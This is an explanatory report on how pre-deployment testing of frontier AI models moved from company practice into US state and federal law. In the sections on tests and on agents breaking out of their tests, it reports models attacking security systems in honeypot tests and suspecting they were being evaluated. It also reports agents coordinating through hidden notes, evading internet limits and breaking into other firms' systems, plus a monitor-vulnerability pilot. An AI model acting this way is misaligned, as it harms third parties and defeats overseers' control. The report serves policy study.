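# Mandatory pre-deployment evaluation of AI models: its path from company practice into law, 2026 to 2032

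## What pre-deployment evaluation is and how a law can require it

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence model before its developer makes it available to others. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, for behaviour that goes against instructions, and for gaps in the safeguards against misuse. The practice applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few companies build, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies began testing voluntarily, but since 2024 the European Union and several American states have made parts of the practice law, and a federal bill reached the US House of Representatives in July 2026. In these texts, "mandatory testing" can mean anything from requiring the company to publish a web page on release day to requiring a government permit before release.

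### What the tests measure

Developers report their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) runs to more than 200 pages and covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model in two configurations, with stricter safeguards in Fable. The tests most relevant to legislation cover biology and chemistry, cyberattack, autonomy, behaviour, and the model's safeguards.

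In biology and chemistry, testers assess how much the model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above the lower threshold and, with some uncertainty, below the higher one.

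Cyber tests are more concrete because testers can check whether attack code works. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's Astra model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser. It then combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the sealed compartment in which web pages run, and executed commands on the computer itself.

Tests of autonomy mostly concern AI research. Anthropic compares the model with its own researchers and asks whether it is speeding up the company's progress beyond the existing trend. To test behaviour, OpenAI used what it calls honeypots, in which it gave its models the hardest tasks from a hacking test and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also tested Astra against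 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the older model.

Testing a model's abilities requires a different version of the model than testing its safeguards. Anthropic tests a version without safeguards to learn what the model can do, and the version with safeguards to learn what the public will get. A statute that requires only that a company test "the model" lets the company choose which version to test.

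### Who tests, and when

Training produces a series of snapshots of a model, and testing can begin on an early one. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and most of the results it published came from the final snapshots. It gave outside evaluators various versions, only some of which had been trained against giving harmful answers.

Outside evaluators include both private and public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), Frontier Design and the nonprofit METR tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI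 before release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the federal scheme for such access as voluntary.

Evaluation results tend to arrive close to the planned release, when they are least welcome. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra did reach that level and had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI did this under its safety framework, a published document in which a developer says which risks it tests for, what results would trigger safeguards, and who decides on release. OpenAI had written the threshold itself and also decided for itself that the new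 safeguards were good enough.

Such results can be hard to trust when a model suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did.

### Deployment and internal use, evaluation and audit

Deployment means making a model available outside the company. The definition in California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes access that a developer gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Without that exception, sending a model to METR for testing would count as deployment.

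Internal use, meaning the developer's own use of a model, starts before external release, and a law that applies only at deployment does not cover that period. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. It published the system card six weeks later, on April 7, and only a limited group of partners got access that month. Staff do real work with unreleased models. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic credits its new model with software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have completed. OpenAI warns that a model with Astra's abilities could also take harmful unauthorised actions during internal development.

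An evaluation tests a model, while an audit checks whether a company did what its safety framework or the law requires. (*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a broader review that can include tests of the model.) The difference matters because a company with a lax framework can easily pass an audit. If the framework promises one biology test per model and no particular response to the result, the auditor confirms only that the test took place.

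The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a bill of July 2026, would separate checking whether developers follow their own frameworks from judging whether those frameworks are adequate. Large developers would pay for a yearly audit of compliance with their own framework. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private evaluator with a government licence, to assess whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. The IVO would assess them continuously and report at least every six months. One reason to prefer this to a single check before release, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that developers keep changing their systems, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

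### Six levels of legal force

The duties that a law can impose fall roughly into six levels, from weakest to strongest.

| Level | What the developer must do | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nothing; all testing is voluntary | US federal law |
| Disclosure | Publish what it tested and what it found | The model report under California's SB 53 |
| Own testing | Test by its own methods and limits | The EU AI Act's duty to evaluate, in-house or externally |
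| Independent evaluation or audit | Let an outsider test the model or check the company's conduct | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Government access before release | Give a public body the model to test before others get it | CAISI's agreements, if they were compulsory |
| Approval before release | Wait for official permission | The licensing that OpenAI advocated in 2023 |

The scale ranks laws by what they require, though developers may do much more. Several American developers let CAISI test their models today, but federal law still belongs in the top row because it does not require them to. A single law can also fit in several rows. SB 53 requires a report, but it also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which comes close to requiring them to test their own models.

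### One release under six laws

Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1 and plans to release it on May 15. Staff start using it immediately. In mid-April, biology tests show that people with a basic technical background get much further towards making a known biological weapon with the model than without it. Better safeguards would help, but they won't be ready until July.

If the law does not require evaluation, the company may wait until July, release the model in May anyway, or skip the tests. Only its own management can stop the release, and the company does not have to disclose the results.

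Under a disclosure law, the company must publish a summary of the tests and their results by May 15. A regulator can punish a missing or false report, but an honest report satisfies the law even if the results are alarming. The company can publish such results and release the model at the same time. Management still decides whether to release the model, but it does so knowing that customers and journalists can read the results.

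A duty of own testing requires a company to run the tests named in its framework and respond to the results as it committed to there. If the framework rules out release without adequate safeguards, a company that releases a model without them in May breaks the law and risks a fine. But the company wrote that rule and can change it. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change, so the public might not learn of a May 14 amendment until June.

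An independent evaluator needs time with the model before release. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, METR, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice recommends at least twenty business days of access, so the evaluator here would have to start around the middle of April. The evaluator can confirm the bad result and put it in writing, but cannot stop the release unless the law makes release depend on the finding. If the law requires a yearly audit instead, the auditor might arrive in November and check the records of a model that has been public for six months, so for this release the law does less than its place on the scale suggests.

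Where government access is compulsory, the company hands the model to a body such as CAISI or UK AISI in April. Officials learn of the danger before the public does and can press for a delay, but access alone doesn't give them the power to order one.

An approval requirement reverses the default. The company must submit its evidence and wait, and if the agency has not answered by May 15, the company cannot release the model. The agency can therefore stop the release either by refusing or by responding slowly.

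Staff have had the model since March in all six cases. Even a strict approval law does not apply to those ten weeks unless it also covers internal use.

### An emergency power to block

A government may also have an emergency power to block a particular model because of a particular danger. This power can accompany any of the six levels, including no duty at all. No federal law required anyone to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but CSIS records that on June 12, 2026 the US government used an export control directive to cut off access to them for people who are not US citizens.

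According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

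That burden of proof distinguishes an emergency power from an approval law. An approval law blocks release until officials approve the model, whereas an emergency power lets the release go ahead unless officials act in time, and they can only act on what they know. In the hypothetical case, a government with no right to information would probably learn of the April result after May 15, if ever. With compulsory access, it would have about a month to decide.

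### Which models a law covers

Most of these laws apply only to models whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. The EU sets it at 10^25 and California at 10^26. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second without pause, would reach the EU threshold in about twelve days and the Californian one in just under four months. If the imaginary model took 5 × 10^25 operations, its developer would have to evaluate it under EU law but would have no obligations for it under California's.

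Legislators like compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is an imperfect measure of danger. Lawfare, a legal publication, cites distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one and can rival its abilities with far less training compute. Outsiders also struggle to estimate how much compute a model used. CSIS, using estimates from May 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, lists only three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the two thresholds. None of the three is Anthropic's, yet Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for the Californian law, so the true number above 10^26 is probably higher.

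Thresholds can change. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. The EU's AI Office can also apply the stricter rules to a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations if it judges the model risky enough.

Many laws add a test of company size to spare small firms. California's fuller duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would test both revenue and spending. A "large" developer would have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years, and a "very large" one would have over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in those costs. A laboratory that has spent $2 billion on AI development over three years and has $100 million in annual revenue would therefore count as large under the federal bill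 but would not face California's fuller duties.

### What a forecast has to specify

Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act call for a report on a new model before, or concurrently with, its deployment. A developer can therefore comply by reporting on release day, whatever the tests found. A law that requires the model to pass a test makes its release depend on the result.

Labels can easily obscure whether a law requires a model to pass a test before release. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, files the FRONTIER Act under "testing requirement", although the bill contains no such test. Two forecasters who put the chance of "mandatory pre-deployment testing" in the United States by 2030 at 70% and 10% might therefore not disagree, if the first would count a bill like this and the second means approval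 before release.

A usable forecast specifies the level of legal force, the jurisdiction and the models covered, and it uses the date the duty takes effect, which can be years after the law is signed. For each jurisdiction, the two most important dates between now and 2032 are the year a law first requires frontier developers to let an outsider test a model before release and the year, if it comes, when release first depends on the result.

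## How testing before release became normal practice without a law

American developers began testing frontier models for dangerous abilities because they had promised to, and federal law still does not require it. The practice started inside the companies and spread to government testers, then to outside assessors with access to the companies' internal systems. Much of this happened in the eight months after April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that could find security flaws in widely used software on an unprecedented scale.

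### Promises and safety frameworks, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their systems, internally and externally, before releasing them. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, made the same promise that September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Companies could choose their own tests and did not promise any particular action if a model did badly.

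Companies set out some of the detail in safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This went well beyond a promise to test, because it made release depend on the results.

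The US government also briefly had a compulsory rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in its history of federal AI policy, but the companies carried on testing.

### The government testers

In November 2023, Britain set up the body now called UK AISI, and the United States announced its own institute, the forerunner of CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

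The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them to suit its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Those three companies joined on May 5, 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, its parent agency, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total may include assessments done after release, which the agreements also provide for, so it does not show how often CAISI tested a model early enough to influence its launch.

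CAISI gets better access than an ordinary customer. Developers often give it versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI can then tell the company what it found. NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to fix a problem and whether to delay release until then.

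UK AISI also depends on developers' consent. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, written by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, nevertheless describes the British government's role in testing as more institutionalised than the American one. Anthropic, an American company, uses both countries' institutes.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the order of June 2

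Until spring 2026, the Trump administration had shown little interest in vetting models. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) across major operating systems and web browsers. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* treats the model as a main reason for the order that followed.

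Officials had two reasons to care about Mythos. Other people could use a model like it to attack government networks, and the government could use it to find the vulnerabilities in them first. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 17. The administration sped up its existing work on AI policy and tried to give more federal agencies access to Mythos, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

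Within about two months, the administration considered making review before release mandatory and rejected the idea. Tom's Hardware cites reports that an early draft of the order would have required such review. A later draft, from May, gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials pushed to cut this to 14. Trump called off the signing in late May, saying that he disliked parts of the text and worried about losing ground to China. The version he signed on June 2 allowed 30 days and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials consulted. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, lists the Secretary's addition as the only other notable change.

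Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the procedure. Officials first develop a classified set of standard tests for cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select. These partners are supposed to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and banking.

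Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, and public release comes after that. A developer that follows the full sequence could therefore hand over a model well over a month before its customers get it. News reports often described the 30 days instead as a period before public release.

Only cyber ability counts towards the designation. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking, even though biological weapons are one of the main dangers that developers' frameworks address. CAISI still tests for biological and chemical risks under its separate agreements.

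Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing scheme, although a developer could not sue to enforce this limit because the order creates no rights against the government. Section 3(c) also leaves in place the powers that officials have under other laws, and the government used one of those powers ten days later.

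### Eighteen days under export controls

The export control directive of June 12 barred people who are not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models until June 30. It effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A company that sells access over the internet can't easily tell which of its users are US citizens.

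Export control law lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. The department's rules also treat some disclosures to foreigners inside the United States as exports. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most of these decisions from the public consultation normally required for federal rules and from the usual challenges in court. The department can restrict a model without testing it or showing that it failed a test.

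It is unclear how much the danger of the models influenced the decision. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, citing the news agency UPI, says the restrictions followed a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. Anthropic had insisted on usage guidelines in its government contracts, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label.

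The episode is therefore weak evidence that the US government will block models that test badly, but much better evidence that it can take a frontier model off the market without a testing law. Developers have to bear this in mind when officials invite them to a voluntary review. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned when Trump signed the June order that the government could use its say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. Levi and colleagues point out a milder pressure, that companies that stay out of the scheme may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

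### A framework that the public cannot read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. On August 3, the White House said it had met the deadline but refused to say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, and those that weren't invited learned about it from the press.

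Most of what is known comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They described a framework that covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them.

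The review tests nearly finished models, so the government sees what the public will get, but the developer has little time to act on a bad result. The review excludes open models. Nolan (2026) observes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that this leaves out the releases Washington worries about most, which come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Open models are also the hardest to withdraw, because a developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

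Nolan takes the limit on employees' access to mean that a developer's staff could not freely use the model while the government reviewed it. If so, the framework restricts internal use, which most deployment rules do not cover. But the restriction would last at most 30 days, apply only to companies that volunteered, and begin after staff had possibly used earlier versions for months.

The White House had still not published the framework by September 10. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. The public knows little about how the framework works in practice beyond a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

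Critics attacked the secrecy from opposite sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the document, arguing that a rulebook known only to tech companies could not protect the public from them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, saw "a de facto licensing regime" taking shape in secret. Both complaints are hard to settle while the text is unpublished, because outsiders can't show that a company ignored the rules and a company can't show that officials exceeded them.

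### Agents that broke out of their tests

During the summer, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself. Most of the break-ins began during the kind of safety or security tests that are meant to make a release safer.

The most serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two OpenAI researchers traced it to early May, when agents in a test of an unreleased model were struggling with their assigned security tasks. The agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. According to a conference talk that Nolan summarises, this grew into a sort of message board where they shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work. The agents got around the limits on their internet access and broke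 into the systems that run Hugging Face's service.

Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In early August, Meta became the third large developer to disclose such a breach. Irregular, an outside firm, had misconfigured a cybersecurity test, giving Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 unintended internet access. The model then broke into another company's system and made changes to it. During tests at UK AISI in July, models also acted against real people and organisations.

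The concern with Mythos had been what customers might do with a released model. The OpenAI case involved an unreleased model and no customers, so a check on release day would have come too late. Preventing a repeat requires someone to examine how the developer runs and monitors its models internally, which an evaluator with access only to the finished model can't do.

### Assessors inside the companies

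Most outside evaluators have tested frontier models remotely, by sending prompts to a version the developer makes available. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee, including internal systems, staff and documents, and usually work in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two embedded assessments.

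In a three-week pilot in March 2026, one METR employee attacked part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, spending six days on site. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The pilot shows that a single outsider with good access can find real faults, while the OpenAI investigation shows how little a team can establish after an incident when it has only a few days and restricted data.

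Amodei and Altman then committed their companies to embedded assessments. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

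OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and can ask the assessors to delay a report. Even a short delay could matter, because a report published after a launch can't inform the decision to launch.

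Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. They want evaluators to say whether redactions affect the conclusions. They also want evaluators to be able to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. They prefer continuous assessment to occasional visits.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks on behalf of the regulator. The daily routine is similar, but METR works inside Anthropic by agreement, whereas bank examiners have a statutory right to enter, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot send them away.

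### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration had just decided to replace the term "artificial intelligence".) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among the signatories. Each company committed to four steps, as set out in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026):

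1. Run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, including on cyber, biological and chemical threats.
2. Have an internal team check that the controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them as well.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

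The first step also includes making sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this wording to the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. The controls apply during training, the stage when the Hugging Face attack happened.

But none of the four steps includes giving the government access to a model before release or sets a test result that should delay a launch. A company could follow all of them and still release a model whose tests had gone badly. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls operate "as intended", in the wording reported by CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, but the company decides what the controls are intended to do.

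The accord also has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or which standards they apply. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it sets no common testing method either, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei was more cautious, saying at the White House that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

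### How firm the practice is

Large developers seem set to keep testing their models before release. They need the results for their own purposes, and leading companies have added outside scrutiny in each of the past few years. It is much less certain that developers will act on a bad result.

OpenAI provides the best evidence that companies will hold back models voluntarily. It delayed Astra over the model's cyber abilities and held back Astra 6.1 after internal tests. No law required either decision, and a delay is expensive for a company competing to have the best model on the market.

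During 2026, Anthropic became more willing to accept outside scrutiny but less willing to commit in advance to stopping. In February, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that continue, so the pressure to abandon such a promise is greatest when it is supposed to take effect. Eight months after dropping the commitments, Anthropic gave METR access. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the February decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

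Even the commitments to outside testing leave developers a lot of discretion. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks, which both provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which promises work with third parties "when available and feasible". A developer that skipped outside testing for an urgent release could plausibly claim to have kept its commitment.

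The government's side of the arrangement has been unstable too. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, took the job in April 2026 and resigned three months later, and the Commerce Department appointed an acting replacement. The agency then changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a news report that in October the administration was planning to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A voluntary agreement depends more on the people running it than a statutory duty to test, which would survive such a reshuffle. A future administration could also let the agreement lapse without asking Congress.

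### How voluntary practice becomes legal text

Legislators who want to regulate frontier models can use vocabulary that the companies have already written. Safety frameworks were voluntary in 2023, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and follow one. The EU's code of practice goes further on outside testing, because companies that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and adds a yearly independent audit.

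When a law copies existing practice, the largest developers find it hard to call the duty unworkable because they already perform it, and a legislature with little technical staff can rely on procedures that someone has tried. The drawback is that the law may also copy the companies' discretion. A duty to describe how a developer uses third parties is much weaker than a duty to use them before every release, and a developer might meet it by writing that it uses them "as appropriate". Illinois therefore has to rely mainly on the yearly audit to limit that discretion.

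Laws also influence voluntary practice. Illinois had already enacted its audit requirement when the six companies accepted outside auditors in the White House accord, so a company active in Illinois gave up less by agreeing to an audit than it would have a year earlier. The signatories also wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn their four steps into law.

A practice can gain legal weight without a new statute. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards of care, the level of caution that the law expects of a reasonable company. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of that standard, though not conclusive evidence. If a model caused serious harm and its developer had skipped the outside tests that its competitors routinely ran, the victims' lawyers could argue that the developer had fallen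 below the standard, an argument that was not available in 2022. They could use it only after the harm had occurred, and they would have to show that testing would have prevented it.

This route from custom to law works best for duties that developers have already accepted, such as publishing a framework, running tests and letting an auditor in. It works much less well for requiring developers to get approval before release. No outsider can stop a launch under the CAISI agreements, the June order or the September accord, so a legislature that wanted to create that power would have no industry practice to copy.

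## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have made the safety framework enforceable in court. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois delays its most important duties until 2028. The three laws share most of their wording, and none lets a state official stop a release because the model tested badly.

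### How a company's own framework becomes a legal duty

SB 53 requires a large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to write a framework covering ten topics. The framework must describe the thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and its use of outside assessors. It must also explain how the company reviews all this before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The statute, which AGORA reproduces in full, leaves the choice of thresholds, tests and safeguards to the company.

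The developer must then publish the framework and comply with it. Kodama and Chen tell laboratory staff that the commitments in a framework are legally binding. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information is enough. Every three months, the developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models.

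The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that departs from its framework, fails to publish a required document, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt, which protects a developer that honestly misjudged a model but not one that hid a bad result.

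SB 53 gives companies a reason to write their frameworks vaguely. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that crosses its biology threshold until outside testers have failed to break the safeguards, the company violates the law by releasing the model while testers can still break them, even if nobody is hurt. A competitor whose framework promises only to "consider" the testers' findings can lawfully do the same thing. New York's law reduces this incentive slightly by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one.

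The framework has to address only catastrophic risk, which all three statutes define in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Hacking by a criminal who closely directs a model may well fall outside this definition, although that kind of misuse was the main worry about Claude Mythos Preview.

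Developers above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue have lighter duties. They must report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements and publish a basic report at release. The report must give details such as the model's intended uses, but it need not include test results. In all three statutes, though, the clause that sets the main fines names only large developers.

### The three statutes compared

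| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Fuller duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
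| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for these fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Outside check on the developer | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
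| Level of legal force | Disclosure, plus own testing as far as the framework promises it | Same as California | Disclosure at first, independent audit from 2028 |

A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it. A company could rationally pay the fine to avoid delaying an important release, although it would also have to defend a public lawsuit over its safety record.

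A company that serves customers in all three states will tend to follow the strictest version of each rule. It will probably write one framework with the detail New York requires, report incidents within 72 hours, and hire an auditor to comply with Illinois law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the state laws as an emerging de facto national standard for transparency.

### What New York removed and what it kept

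The New York legislature passed a considerably stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025).

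An amendment removed the ban on risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that changes a bill the governor has agreed to sign. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. It includes a statement of legislative intent, also found in California's law, that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but this statement creates no duty to withhold a model.

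The change also reduced the duties of laboratories that spend heavily on training but earn little. The original bill would have counted them as large developers, but the final law gives them only the lighter duties until their revenue passes $500 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, California's text replaced much of the original bill's, but several New York provisions remained.

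Unlike California, New York has an office with the power to write rules. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, and large developers pay its costs. The office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. New York could therefore tighten its disclosure rules without new legislation, but the office would have difficulty using its power over reporting to ban releases.

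The RAISE Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact people. This does not amount to approval before release, because the statement contains no test results and the Act does not give the office a power to reject it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalties. Illinois has a similar filing requirement, also from January 2027, which does not amount to approval before release either.

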